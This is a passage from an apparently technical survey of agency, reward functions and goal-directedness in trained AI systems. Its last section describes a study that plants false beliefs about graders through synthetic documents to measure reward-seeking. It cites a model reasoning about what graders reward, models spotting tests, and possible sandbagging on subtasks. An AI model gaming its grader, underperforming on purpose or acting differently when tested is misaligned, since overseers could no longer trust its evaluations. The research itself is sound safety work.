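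It also makes the experiments easy to run. An investigator could give a model a software tool with two buttons, swap what the buttons do, and see whether the model learns from the results to press the other one. To find out whether the model chooses buttons for their consequences, the investigator could then disconnect both buttons, make sure the model knows they no longer work, and change which result counts as success. A model that still switches buttons is probably following associations between the wording of the task and the buttons.

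Researchers disagree about what such tests would show. MacDermott and colleagues use Dennett's ranking of agents by whether they adapt through evolution, experience, planning or learning from others. They place language models at the highest level because the models learn from human text in training and can be taught through prompts. *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* ranks systems by causal knowledge instead, and puts language models at the bottom because they work with correlations between prompts and responses. It contrasts them with self-driving cars, which model how their actions affect the world. Neither work tests its classification. The low ranking is more plausible for a model that only answers questions than for one that runs commands and reads the results, because those results are evidence of what its actions cause.

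### Objections to the division into variables and mechanisms

Ryan Carey, who co-wrote *Agent Incentives*, objected in the same online discussion that the definition works only after someone has divided the system into ordinary variables and mechanisms. A physical system doesn't come with this division, so the investigator has to decide what counts as a policy and what counts as a representation of the action's effects. The definition needs a representation because an action's real effects come too late to cause it. Carey asked whether a spinal reflex is a policy, and whether an ant's decision to fight comes from a representation of a desire to save its queen. Carey doubted that these questions have right answers, and thought the definition was better at showing how hard it is to identify agents than at showing how to identify them.

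Everitt agreed that the method relies on the division, but pointed to the slot-machine derivation, where the division follows from the ordinary variables of a repeated game. The reflex would be different if humans had evolved in a different world, so it gets its agency from evolution, as the thermostat does from its designers. Everitt wanted to distinguish these cases from "proper agents", which adapt without being evolved, designed or trained again. Humans would qualify and the ant probably wouldn't, though Everitt described these thoughts as half-developed.

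The answer about repeated games suits machine learning, where training usually consists of many similar episodes. It is less helpful for a situation that occurs once, or for an agent that changes its whole approach mid-episode after a single surprise. Under inherited agency, if a plumber searches a riverbed for a rock that fits the pipe, the rock and the plumber together are an agent, even though the rock is identical to one that rolled there by accident. The rock's agentic origin explains why it fits, but doesn't help predict what it will do next. The idea of a proper agent is more useful for forecasting what a deployed AI system will do in new circumstances.

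### What a system must learn in order to adapt

Richens and Everitt (2024) proved in *Robust agents learn causal world models* that a system able to adapt to enough changes without retraining must have learned a causal model of its environment. Their example is a doctor who moves to a ward where all the patients have received some treatment. The doctor knows about the treatment but can't experiment on the patients. To keep making good decisions after every such move, the doctor has to know how treatments affect diseases and how diseases cause symptoms.

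The proof finds the point at which a change reverses the best decision. Suppose a system guesses whether the cheese is on the left or the right, and scores 1 for a correct guess. An investigator announces that the cheese will be put on the left with probability m, and will otherwise stay where it is. If the cheese was originally on the right with probability q, it is now there with probability (1 − m)q, so an optimal system switches its guess to the left when that probability falls below one half. A system that switches at m = 4/9 must be acting on q = 0.9. By combining changes to several variables, Richens and Everitt recover the whole causal graph and its probabilities, including relations between variables that the system never observes.

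The theorem has demanding conditions. The system must do well after every local change to any variable that affects the utility, and after every random mixture of such changes. A local change resets or transforms a variable without reference to the others. The best decision must depend on the environment, and the decision must not affect the utility through the environment. The last condition holds for classifiers and predictors, but not for Markov decision processes or the mouse, whose choice affects its utility through its position. Richens and Everitt expected that they could remove this condition, and *A Unifying Perspective on Causal World Models* (2026) cites a later paper titled *Agents robust to distribution shifts learn causal world models even under mediation*. The result also fails for a negligible set of finely tuned environments. If a system falls slightly short of optimal, the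 error in the recovered model grows in proportion to the shortfall, and weak causal links may be missing.

A training process that retrains the policy on fresh data from each new environment can produce a good policy every time without having a causal model beforehand. It can therefore be an agent by Kenton and colleagues' definition even though the theorem does not apply to it.

A second theorem concerns new goals in place of new environments. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, consider a system that receives goals made up of as many as n steps, such as reaching one state and then another. For every such goal, its chance of success must be at least 1 − δ times the best achievable chance. They show that an outsider can work out from the policy alone how likely each action is to lead from one state to another. If the true probability of a transition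 is P, the estimate P̂ satisfies

|P̂ − P| ≤ √(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

For a transition with probability 0.5 and a system that always does as well as possible, the error is at most 0.1 when n is 51 and 0.05 when n is 201. For a system that succeeds half as often as the best possible one, the error is at most 0.1 when n is 101. The method is to offer the system a choice between two incompatible goals and treat its choice as evidence of which goal is more likely to succeed.

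The proof assumes a finite, fully observed environment with fixed rules, in which every state can be reached from every other. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the result to partially observed environments. The theorem does not apply to systems that pursue only immediate outcomes. Richens and colleagues constructed a policy that is optimal for all such goals whatever the transition probabilities are, so the probabilities cannot be inferred from the policy. Systems with longer-term goals may also lack accurate estimates of rare events.

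Richens and colleagues tested a simplified version of the method in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. The trained systems failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's assumption, but the average error of the recovered model was still low. The error fell roughly in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the length of the goals at which the systems were competent.

Both theorems prove that the policy contains enough information to reconstruct a model, but not that the system consults a model or plans with it. They also don't reveal what a system wants, since the investigator has to know the utility or goal to interpret its choices. Richens and colleagues also describe a variant that would help a modeller draw the diagram of a system's own beliefs. It assumes that the system pursues its goals nearly as well as its own model of the world allows, even if that model is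 wrong. The same algorithm then recovers what the system believes its actions do.

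## When a trained system can be said to have a reward function

An investigator who knows which part of a system is the agent, and what it believes its actions do, still has to fill in the utility node. Analysts usually put the training reward there, on the grounds that the system has a reward function. People use that phrase for four different claims, which need different evidence:

1. Developers trained the system with a reward function. This is true if the training algorithm used the function's output to adjust the system, and anyone with the training code can check it.
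2. The system contains a representation of a reward function and plans by it. This is true if something inside the system scores the outcomes it predicts, and the scores determine what it does. To confirm this, a researcher would have to find the scores, alter them and see the system's choices change to match.
3. A reward function is the best description of the system's behaviour. This is true if the assumption that the system maximises the function predicts its choices better than rival descriptions do, including choices that nobody used to fit the function.
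4. The system's preferences satisfy axioms that guarantee a reward function. This is true if its choices among all possible gambles obey certain consistency conditions, whatever goes on inside it.

Suppose developers reward a simulated mouse for reaching cheese, and it learns the fixed rule "go right". They trained it with a reward function, but the rule doesn't refer to cheese or involve planning. Conversely, a chess program with a hand-written scoring rule uses a score to plan, but nobody trained it.

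### The axioms behind a utility function

The best-known guarantee is a theorem of John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern. It concerns an agent that compares lotteries, which are probability distributions over outcomes, and it has four axioms:

- Completeness: given any two lotteries, the agent either prefers one or is indifferent between them.
- Transitivity: if the agent likes A at least as much as B, and B at least as much as C, it likes A at least as much as C.
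- Independence: mixing A and B with the same chance of a third lottery C does not change which of them the agent prefers.
- Continuity: if the agent prefers A to B and B to C, it is indifferent between B and some mixture of A and C.

An agent's preferences satisfy all four conditions if and only if there is a function u such that the agent always prefers the lottery with the higher expected u. The function is unique except for its zero point and unit.

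For example, suppose cheese has a utility of 1 and no food has a utility of 0. If a mouse is indifferent between a cracker and a 60% chance of cheese, the cracker has a utility of 0.6. An even chance of cheese or a cracker then has an expected utility of 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.8, so the mouse must prefer this gamble to a 75% chance of cheese. The numbers summarise the mouse's preferences, and the theorem does not imply that the mouse computes them.

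### From utilities to rewards

A utility for each outcome is not enough for reinforcement learning, because the agent receives reward step by step. The computer scientist Richard Sutton proposed the reward hypothesis, that every goal amounts to maximising the expected sum of a numerical reward. Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, worked out the conditions a goal must meet for this to hold. They treat a goal as a set of preferences over histories, which are finite sequences of observations and actions.

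If those preferences satisfy the four axioms, every history has a utility, and one can define the reward for each step as the amount by which it raises the utility of the history so far. But that reward may depend on everything that has already happened. A Markov reward, the usual kind in reinforcement learning, depends only on the latest observation and action. To guarantee one, Bowling and colleagues add a fifth axiom, temporal γ-indifference. It requires that putting the same step t in front of two histories A and B multiplies the difference in their value by a factor γ(t) between 0 and 1:

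u(t, then A) − u(t, then B) = γ(t) × [u(A) − u(B)]

A mouse that normally prefers cheese to a cracker, but prefers the cracker after a minute in the cold, violates this for every γ. The left side is negative and the right side can't be. With all five axioms, and only with all five, there is a Markov reward r for which the value of a history is the reward for its first step plus the discounted value of the rest:

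u(t, then h) = r(t) + γ(t) × u(h)

The discount γ can differ from step to step, whereas in an ordinary Markov decision process it is constant.

Some simple tasks fail the fifth axiom. Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, proved that there are tasks that no Markov reward can express, whether the task is a set of acceptable policies, a ranking of policies or a ranking of trajectories. One of their examples has two states and two actions, and the agent has to choose a different action in each state. Imagine that the agent passes through two rooms in turn and must turn left in one and right in the other. The reward for each turn depends only on the room and the direction, so the four policies' values satisfy

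V(left, right) + V(right, left) = V(left, left) + V(right, right)

since both sides add up the same four rewards. If the two acceptable policies are optimal, the other two must be optimal as well. Allowing the acceptable policies to have unequal values doesn't help, because they can't both beat policies that have the same total.

A reward function can express the task if the state includes the direction of the first turn, since the reward can then be 1 for turning the other way. The same change works for another of the paper's examples, always moving in the same direction on a grid where the state records only the agent's position. A claim that no reward function expresses a task therefore always depends on what the state includes.

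Tasks that no Markov reward function can express are not rare. Abel, Dabney and colleagues drew 200 random sets of acceptable policies for each setting they tested, mostly in environments with four states and three actions. In nearly every setting, Markov rewards could express only some of the sets, and the fraction they could express fell as the acceptable policies became less alike. They also proved that a task can have a suitable reward function in each of two environments but no single function that works in both.

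Some goals that involve risk also cannot be expressed by a Markov reward. Bowling and colleagues consider an agent that receives 0 or 1 at random and then chooses 0 or 1. Always choosing 1 gives a total of 1 or 2, with a mean of 1.5 and a variance of 0.25. Choosing the opposite of the first number always gives a total of 1. If the designer scores each policy by its mean total minus more than twice the variance, the second policy is better, but the agent can follow it only by remembering the first number. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024) gives exact conditions under which a Markov reward can express risk-sensitive goals, goals with several objectives, and "modal" goals, which concern what an agent could do as well as what it does.

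Limits on average harm violate independence. Suppose a delivery robot should deliver as many parcels as possible while breaking at most one a day on average. Plan A delivers 4 and breaks none, while plan B delivers 10 and breaks 2, so A is better because B exceeds the limit. If the robot instead has an equal chance of following the plan or staying in the depot, A delivers 2 on average and breaks none, while B delivers 5 and breaks 1. B is now better because it meets the limit and delivers more. Completeness is also open to doubt. Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan (2024), in *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning*, point out that it rules out goals whose parts can't be compared, as may be the case with happiness and justice.

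All these results also apply to the preferences of a designer who wants to train a system. The theorem then guarantees that some reward function expresses what the designer wants, but not that a system trained on that function will want the same thing.

### The argument from sure losses

If the axioms held for every capable agent, an analyst could assume a utility function without knowing anything else about the system. The usual argument that they do hold is that agents who violate them lose things they value. Arbital's *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* describes someone who prefers onion pizza to pineapple, pineapple to mushroom and mushroom to onion. They pay a penny to swap mushroom for pineapple, then accept free swaps to onion and back to mushroom, and end up with the original slice and one penny less. Philosophers call such a sequence of trades a money pump. A sufficiently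 capable AI system would presumably avoid such losses, so it would have to behave as if it maximised expected utility.

Arbital limits the conclusion to outward behaviour. Suppose a hospital administrator saves as many lives as the budget allows by accepting every option that costs less than $500,000 per life and rejecting every option above $600,000. If no options lie in between, the choices are equally consistent with a price of $510,000 or $590,000 per life, and the administrator may never have thought of any price.

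Thornley (2023) objects in *There are no coherence theorems* that no theorem supports the argument. The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem does not involve losses. Dutch book arguments, which show that certain bettors are sure to lose, restrict an agent's degrees of belief but not its preferences. The complete class theorem links avoiding inferior policies with maximising expected utility, but it assumes that preferences are complete and transitive.

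Thornley considers completeness the most doubtful axiom. An agent has a preferential gap between a Fabergé egg and a lost wedding album if it prefers neither, and still prefers neither when a dollar is added to the egg. An indifferent agent would prefer the egg with the dollar to the album. A trader could try to exploit the gap by offering the album in exchange for the egg and the dollar, and then the egg alone in exchange for the album. The agent might accept both trades and lose a dollar.

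However, the agent's preferences don't force it to accept the second trade. Thornley proposes that such agents never choose an option that is worse than one they have already turned down. Under this rule, the agent refuses the egg alone and keeps the album, because it has already given up the egg and the dollar. If the agent's strict preferences are transitive and it can foresee all the offers, the rule never makes it act against a preference. That could happen only if every remaining outcome were worse than something the agent gave up earlier, and an agent that looked ahead would not have given it up.

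Within one sequence of trades, this agent behaves just like one that preferred the album all along. An observer could fit a utility function to that sequence, but perhaps not one that also fits the agent's choices on other occasions. Thornley's reply therefore shows that an agent can avoid sure losses without complete preferences, but not that trained systems will have preferential gaps.

Gustafsson's *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022) defends completeness, transitivity, independence and continuity as requirements of rationality, but finds compelling money pumps only for the first three. An agent that would pay a penny to avoid any chance of disaster, however small, violates continuity without suffering a sure loss. According to Thornley, Gustafsson's arguments for the axioms other than completeness assume completeness, so they do not apply to an agent with preferential gaps.

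Other philosophers doubt that training would remove every exploitable preference. A money pump works only if somebody knows about the preference, wants to exploit it and can offer the right trades. Fraud and threats work even on agents with consistent preferences, so an agent may gain more from learning to detect them. Checking every choice for consistency also takes computation. Company boards that decide by majority vote can prefer X to Y, Y to Z and Z to X, yet their companies survive in competitive markets. On this view, competition pushes systems towards consistency in situations where inconsistency causes large losses, and an analyst can at most treat expected utility as an approximation.

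### Fitting a reward function to behaviour

Whatever its preferences, some utility function fits everything a system does. For any policy π that chooses one action in each state, let

R(s, a) = 1 if a is the action π chooses in state s, and 0 otherwise.

The policy then maximises R. The same construction works for a chess champion and a broken thermostat, and for the pizza eater if the utilities can depend on the order of the swaps. The claim that a system maximises some utility function therefore can't be used to predict its behaviour. The claim becomes testable only when the analyst restricts the function, for example by requiring it to depend only on whether the mouse gets the cheese.

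Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, use this kind of construction to show how little behaviour reveals when the agent may be irrational. They describe an agent by a reward function and a planner, which is a rule that turns reward functions into policies. For any policy and any reward function, there is a planner that connects the two. Suppose a mouse goes right, where the cheese usually is. At least four descriptions fit:

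| What the mouse values | How it chooses | Cheese usually on the right | Cheese usually on the left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Getting cheese | As well as possible | Right | Left |
| Avoiding cheese | As badly as possible | Right | Left |
| Going right | As well as possible | Right | Right |
| Nothing | Always goes right | Right | Right |

Researchers can rule out the last two descriptions by moving the cheese, as in Kenton and colleagues' test for agents. But no behavioural experiment can distinguish the cheese lover from the incompetent cheese hater, because reversing both the reward and the planner always leaves the policy unchanged.

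Armstrong and Mindermann find that simplicity doesn't favour the sensible description, where simplicity is measured by the length of the shortest program that produces a description. Reversing a reward function and its planner takes only a few extra symbols, so the cheese hater is about as simple as the cheese lover. Descriptions such as "values nothing and always does this" are close to the shortest possible, because a program can build them from the policy with little extra code. Realistic descriptions of people are probably longer, since they have to specify how strong each bias is, though the argument for this is informal. All these comparisons assume a reasonable programming language, because a language could be designed in which the sensible description is a single character.

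Inferring what someone wants requires normative assumptions about what counts as a mistake, and observation alone cannot supply them. The problem is less severe for trained AI systems because developers know how the system was trained. A process that reinforces getting cheese is unlikely to produce an agent that hates cheese but gets it anyway because it reliably chooses actions that work against its own goals. But developers can't tell from the training history which of two goals a system has if both earned equal reward throughout training, such as getting cheese and going right when the cheese was always on the right.

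### Many rewards for one rational agent

Even if the analyst knows that the system is perfectly rational, the reward function is only partly identifiable. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, study which changes to a reward function leave the data unchanged. The simplest is to multiply every reward by the same positive number. A less obvious one is potential shaping, in which each state s gets an arbitrary number Φ(s), with Φ = 0 for states that end the episode, and the reward for moving from s to s′ changes to

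R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Suppose a mouse can go left to a crumb worth 1 or right into a hall, from which its next step leads to cheese worth 2. Eating either ends the episode. With γ = 0.9, going right is worth 0 + 0.9 × 2 = 1.8, so the mouse goes right. If Φ is 10 for the hall and 0 everywhere else, entering the hall earns 0.9 × 10 = 9 and moving on to the cheese earns 2 − 10 = −8. Going right is still worth 9 + 0.9 × (−8) = 1.8, and the crumb is still worth 1. The first reward function seems to describe a mouse that wants cheese, and the second a mouse that likes the hall and dislikes cheese, but both prescribe the same behaviour.

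The difference matters if an experimenter changes the setup so that the episode ends as soon as the mouse enters the hall. Under the original function, the hall is now worth 0, so the mouse should go left to the crumb. Under the altered function, the hall is worth 9, so the mouse should go right. An analyst who chose between the functions arbitrarily could therefore wrongly predict how the mouse responds to being stopped.

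Skalse and colleagues also define a transformation that moves reward between the possible results of an action while keeping the action's average reward the same. Suppose the cheese is always on the right and the mouse slips to the opposite side with probability 0.25. A reward of 1 for trying to go right and landing there has the same average as a reward of 3 for trying to go right and slipping left, since 0.75 × 1 = 0.25 × 3. The mouse goes right in both cases. If the floor is altered so that the mouse slips with probability 0.75, the original reward favours trying to go left, which earns 0.75 on average, over trying to go right, which earns 0.25. With the changed reward, trying to go right earns 0.75 × 3 = 2.25 on average, and trying to go left still earns 0.75. In this example, the mouse's choice on the altered floor shows which reward function is correct.

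Ambiguity about the reward function is harmless when every reward function that fits the data gives the same answer to the question at hand. Skalse and colleagues make this precise by grouping all the reward functions that would produce the same data. If they all give the same optimal policy in the environment of interest, it does not matter which one a learning algorithm finds. An analyst can test a conclusion about incentives in the same way, by checking whether it holds for every reward function in the group.

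### Whether training makes reward the goal

Alex Turner argues in *Reward is not the optimization target* that selecting for high reward during training doesn't make reward the trained system's goal. This selection is the usual reason for writing the training reward in the utility node. Turner defines a reward optimiser as an agent that reliably chooses reward without completing the task over completing the task without reward.

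The argument starts from how reward affects a network. A policy-gradient method adjusts the network's parameters θ to make well-rewarded actions more likely. In the simplest version, REINFORCE, the update after taking action a in state s is

change in θ ∝ G × ∇ log π(a | s)

where G is the total reward that followed and ∇ log π(a | s) is the direction that makes the action more probable. Reward determines the size and sign of the update. It need not appear among the network's inputs, and nothing in the formula requires the network to represent it.

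Suppose a person trains a robot by pressing a button whenever it puts rubbish in a bin. Each press updates the robot, strengthening whatever led it to bin the rubbish, such as recognising rubbish and reaching for it. If the robot later learns that the button causes these updates, it has no obvious reason to press the button, because nobody has reinforced decisions aimed at the button. A robot that cares about tidying may even avoid the button, since pressing it would train the robot to care about something else.

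Turner replies to the argument from selection by pointing out that training selects equally for everything that always accompanies reward. If the agent gets reward exactly when it reaches the goal, and the goal is the only red object, training selects for reward, for reaching the goal and for reaching red things. Evolution selected for reproductive success, but people do not generally make it their aim. Some theorems show that certain algorithms converge to a policy that maximises reward, but they assume the agent explores widely enough to discover every source of reward. If these theorems applied to people, everyone would eventually travel to the other side of the world to take a sufficiently rewarding drug found there.

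This argument does not rule out reward becoming a goal. Turner accepts that reinforcement could strengthen thoughts about reward if the agent already had them, and that some people value reward for its own sake. Training on many unrelated tasks, such as solving mazes and writing sonnets, might favour reward as their one common aim. The essay does not analyse how pretraining a language model affects the argument. A note added in September 2023 restricts the argument to model-free policy-gradient methods, which train a policy without using a model to predict the effects of its actions. These include REINFORCE and PPO, a widely used successor.

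That restriction does not apply to systems that plan. AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for Go and other board games, searches through possible continuations and favours moves with a high estimated chance of winning. Winning also earns it reward, so it plans using an estimate of its reward. However, it evaluates only the positions it predicts. It does not represent the computer memory that records the reward, so it cannot prefer a false record of a win to a real one.

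Critics also reply that a model-free method can produce a policy that itself optimises reward. If only the left of two slot machines pays out during training, a network without memory learns to choose the left machine, and it keeps doing so if the payouts are swapped after training. If the payouts sometimes swap during training, a recurrent network, which has a memory and receives its past rewards as inputs, can learn to change machines after a few failures, even when its parameters are frozen. The same training algorithm can produce both networks.

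This is a good objection to inferring anything from the training method alone. But the recurrent network is not yet a reward optimiser in Turner's sense, because in this game getting the payout is the task. To find out whether a system pursues reward or the task, researchers have to create situations where the two require different actions.

### Reward as evidence of value

Another possibility is that an agent uses reward to learn what is valuable. *Evidentialism about Reward* (de Font-Reaulx, 2026) proposes this as an account of human and animal motivation, meant to solve a puzzle about what reward corresponds to in a brain. Signals from food or injury are simple enough to drive learning, but if people ultimately pursued those signals, science and love would be mere means of producing them. People more plausibly pursue goals such as truth or their children's welfare, but they acquire such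 goals by learning, which already requires something to aim at.

de Font-Reaulx therefore separates the signal from the target. The target is "basic value", a quantity that the mind tries to estimate, and the signal is evidence about it, much as light on the retina is evidence of how far away an object is. In the formal version, an unobserved parameter θ fixes the basic value u_θ(s, a, s′) of each transition. The agent keeps a probability distribution over θ and updates it after each observation.

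Suppose an agent thinks a new food is equally likely to be good or bad. Good food produces a reward signal with probability 0.9 and bad food with probability 0.2. After a signal, the probability that the food is good rises to 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.2), or about 0.82. If the agent instead presses a button that always produces the signal, the probability stays at 0.5, because the signal is equally likely whether the food is good or bad. A rational agent of this kind has no reason to press the button, because the resulting signal would be misleading evidence about what it is trying to achieve.

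Such an agent does not need explicit probabilities. De Font-Reaulx notes that a standard learning rule, which moves each value estimate towards the latest signal plus the estimated value of what follows, converges on the right values in simple settings if the signal is correct on average. The rule fails if the signal is systematically misleading, for example if sugar triggers the signal but the true target is healthy eating.

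The proposal shows that an agent can learn from reward without pursuing it, but not that any trained AI system does. The learning rule would be the same if the system pursued the reward signal itself, so evidence for the proposal would have to come from a system that discounts rewards it can identify as fake.

### What to write in the utility node

If an analyst knows only that a system's preferences over histories satisfy von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms, the diagram can have a utility node, but that node needs arrows from every observation and action that might matter. If the preferences also satisfy Bowling and colleagues' fifth axiom, the diagram can have a separate utility node for each time step. With a constant discount, each node needs arrows only from the current observation and action. If the discount varies with what happens, each node also needs arrows from the earlier steps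 that determine its weight. If the preferences are incomplete, a single number in the node cannot represent them. The axioms do not specify which outcomes have high utility, so they cannot establish that the system has a preference for cheese, approval or its own survival.

A reward function fitted to behaviour can fill in the utility node, but other functions usually fit equally well. The analyst should repeat the analysis with those functions and keep the conclusions they all share. In the example of the mouse and the hall, the functions all predict that the mouse will go right when nothing interrupts it, but their predictions differ on what it will do if someone ends the episode in the hall.

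If researchers have found a quantity that the system represents and uses to plan, that quantity belongs in the utility node, even if it differs from the training reward. The diagram can then support predictions about unfamiliar situations, as long as the system keeps planning the same way. If the system treats reward as evidence about an unknown θ, the diagram needs a chance node for θ, with arrows to the utility node and the reward signal. An information link runs from the reward signal to later decisions, but no arrow runs from the signal to the utility node.

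If the analyst knows only how developers trained the system, the training reward belongs in the utility node only when the diagram represents training. To predict what the finished system will do when the training reward and the things that accompanied it no longer occur together, the analyst has to add an assumption about which of them the system pursues.

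## Measuring what a trained system pursues

Any assumption about what a system pursues implies predictions about its behaviour, which researchers can check. They can score how well a candidate utility function predicts the system's choices, or change the system's situation or beliefs so that two candidate goals predict different actions.

### Maximum entropy goal-directedness

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, turn Dennett's intentional stance into a score. Their measure, maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG), shows how well a candidate utility function U predicts a decision. The prediction can't simply be the optimal policy, because a system may pursue a goal clumsily. For every achievable level of expected utility, they therefore take the most random policy that reaches it, which assumes nothing about the system beyond how well it does. When there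 is one decision, these policies have the form

π_β(d | s) ∝ exp(β × E[U | d, s])

where s is what the system observes and β is how strongly it favours better actions. A β of 0 means choosing at random, and a very large β means choosing almost optimally. If there are n possible actions, the score of the system's actual policy π is

MEG_U(π) = max over β of E_π[ln π_β(D | S) − ln(1/n)]

This is how much better the best of these policies predicts the system's choices than random guessing does.

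In the paper's example, a mouse sees whether the cheese is on the left or the right, each equally likely, and goes towards it 80% of the time. There is no ice. Getting the cheese is worth 1 and missing it −1. The best prediction has β = ln 2, which also gives moving towards the cheese a probability of 0.8. Its average log probability is

0.8 × ln 0.8 + 0.2 × ln 0.2 = −0.50

Random guessing gets ln 0.5 = −0.69, so the mouse scores 0.19. A mouse that always goes to the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum for a choice between two actions, and so does a mouse that always avoids it, because β can be negative. The score measures how unlikely it is that the mouse's success or failure is accidental.

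The result doesn't depend on the units of utility, but it does depend on which utility function the analyst proposes and on where the mouse happened to be tested. The same calculation gives these scores:

| Mouse's behaviour | Chance that the cheese is on the right | Score for getting cheese | Score for being on the right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goes to the cheese 80% of the time | 0.5 | 0.19 | 0 |
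| Always goes to the cheese | 0.5 | 0.69 | 0 |
| Always goes right | 0.5 | 0 | 0.69 |
| Always goes right | 0.9 | 0.37 | 0.69 |
| Always goes right | 1 | 0.69 | 0.69 |

The last three mice have the same policy. If the cheese was always on the right, the mouse's behaviour fits the goal of reaching cheese exactly as well as the goal of going right. MEG therefore measures how well a goal explains behaviour in the situations tested, and a high score is no evidence that the system will pursue the same goal in a different situation. MacDermott and colleagues suggest that interventions like those of Kenton and colleagues might separate true goals from spurious ones, but leave this to future work.

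An analyst who has no particular utility function in mind can search a class of them, such as every function of some chosen variables, and report the highest score. That score depends heavily on the choice of variables. Any policy that never randomises gets the maximum score for its own actions, so it would be uninformative to measure how goal-directed a language model is towards the text it writes. If the analyst leaves out the variable the system pursues, the score may be misleadingly low.

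MEG also can't distinguish means from ends. MacDermott and colleagues prove that if a variable blocks every path between the decision and the goal, the system scores at least as high for that variable as for the goal. For example, a system that flips a switch only to light a lamp scores at least as high for the switch as for the lamp.

The measure was tested in a simulated grid of 4 by 10 squares, with a cliff along one edge and a gust of wind that sometimes pushes the agent towards it. Scores fell towards zero as the agent's moves were made more random. They also fell when the goal was enlarged from one square to four, since reaching an easier goal is weaker evidence of trying. But a search over possible utility functions still produced high scores, because the agent always headed for the nearest goal squares. The best-fitting function assigned utility only to those squares, so it was narrower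 than the reward the agent had been optimal for.

### Whether a model tries its hardest

A low score on such a measure may mean that a system is indifferent to the goal or that it is bad at reaching it. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, try to remove the effect of ability. They define goal-directedness as a model's propensity to use the resources and capabilities it has to achieve a given goal:

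GD = (actual performance − random performance) / (performance with full use of its abilities − random performance)

Suppose a model has to build the tallest tower it can from two blocks. Random choices give 15 cm on average, and the model's abilities would allow 18 cm. If the model averages 17 cm, its goal-directedness is 2/3. A model that measures badly can still score 1 if it does as well as its poor measurements allow.

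It is hard to determine what the model could have done. In the tower task, blocks are between 5 and 10 cm high, and each measurement has a random error with a standard deviation of 10% of the height. The model can measure as often as it likes. The researchers first had each model only estimate one block's height and recorded its errors. They then simulated a builder that makes errors of that size and picks the two blocks that seem tallest. In other tasks, the model had to divide blocks into two towers of nearly equal height, or build the towers while 20% of actions went wrong and passages from Wikipedia interrupted the updates.

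The study tested eight models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind in March and April 2025, with 30 runs for each combination of task and number of blocks. Most fell short of full goal-directedness even though no task in the main set had more than five blocks. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest. In a typical failure, a model took fewer measurements when estimating heights was only the first step of a larger task. Scores were fairly consistent across tasks, and prompts urging the models to try harder helped only somewhat. All eight models are now old, and the study left out reasoning models because they often made up the environment's replies. The scores are therefore weak evidence about current agents, but the method should stay useful for longer.

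Using subtasks to estimate how well a model could do on a whole task would fail if the task required an ability that none of the subtasks measured. A lack of ability would then look like a lack of effort. If a model held back on the subtasks, the test would underestimate its abilities and overestimate its effort on the main task. Because the experimenters choose the goal, even a perfect score shows only that the model works hard at what it is told to do, not whether it has goals of its own or whether they are stable.

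*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) addresses the problem of ability by looking inside the model. It changes the environment in controlled ways and uses probes, which are simple classifiers trained on a network's internal activity, to decode where the agent believes things are and which steps it plans to take. Researchers can then judge an action by the agent's own beliefs. For example, an agent that walks away from its goal because it has misread the map is still pursuing the goal. Probes can also mislead, because information can be present in a network without affecting its behaviour.

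### Utility functions fitted to stated choices

One can look for goals that nobody assigned to a model by asking it what it prefers. *Utility Engineering* (2025) does this across many scenarios and checks whether a single consistent utility function accounts for the answers. It reports that language models' preferences become more coherent as the models become more capable, and describes the result as an emergent value system. It also warns that adjusting a model's outward behaviour may not be enough to control it.

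A common way to fit such a function assumes that the probability of choosing A over B depends only on the difference in their utilities:

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(u(A) − u(B))))

If a model chooses A over B 80% of the time, a logistic choice model puts A's utility ln 4, or about 1.39, above B's. If it also chooses B over C 80% of the time, A is 2.77 above C, and the model should choose A over C 94% of the time. If these numbers are also von Neumann-Morgenstern utilities, the model should be indifferent between B and an even chance of A or C. If it chose A over C only half the time, no such utility function would fit its choices. A model can fail this test because the utilities may depend only on the outcomes described, unlike the trivial reward function that fits any policy.

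Passing a consistency test is weaker evidence of a model's goals than it seems. Keeping answers consistent is a skill, so a more capable model could become more consistent without pursuing any goal more strongly. It could also be describing what a consistent character would choose. The question format can distort the results too. If a model always picks the first option, averaging over both orders will make it appear exactly indifferent between all the options.

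A fitted function belongs in a utility node only if it predicts what the model does when its choices have consequences. For example, researchers could give a model tools and a limited budget and see whether it spends the budget as its stated preferences imply. *Utility Engineering* is about stated preferences, so its coherence result doesn't establish that a model would act on the same values when working as an agent.

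### Changing what a model believes its grader rewards

Testing whether a trained system pursues its training reward is unusually hard. In training, an automated process called the grader scores the model's answers. As long as the grader rewards what the developers intended, a model that pursues a high score behaves just like one that pursues what they intended.

*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) separated the two by giving models false beliefs. The researchers, from OpenAI and the safety evaluator Apollo Research, define reward-seeking as the degree to which a model represents its grader and acts on its beliefs about what the grader rewards. This definition covers both models that want approval for its own sake and models that want it as a means to something else, such as avoiding modification.

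Stating the grader's preference in the prompt works poorly because capable models may recognise that they are being tested. One model reasoned that it should side with users because graders would reward that. Højmark and colleagues instead fine-tuned models on about 4,600 invented documents for each belief, such as memos, news articles and training manuals. The documents described what somebody preferred but never showed an AI acting on that preference, so the models had no behaviour to copy.

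Changing beliefs about the grader alone was not enough. A model that learned that the grader liked a certain coding style tended to infer that users and developers liked it too. The researchers therefore trained one copy of a model to believe that the grader preferred one style and users the opposite, and another copy to believe the reverse. The styles were matters of taste, such as single or double quotation marks. The measure of reward-seeking is

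gap = (rate of style f when the grader prefers f) − (rate of style f when users prefer f)

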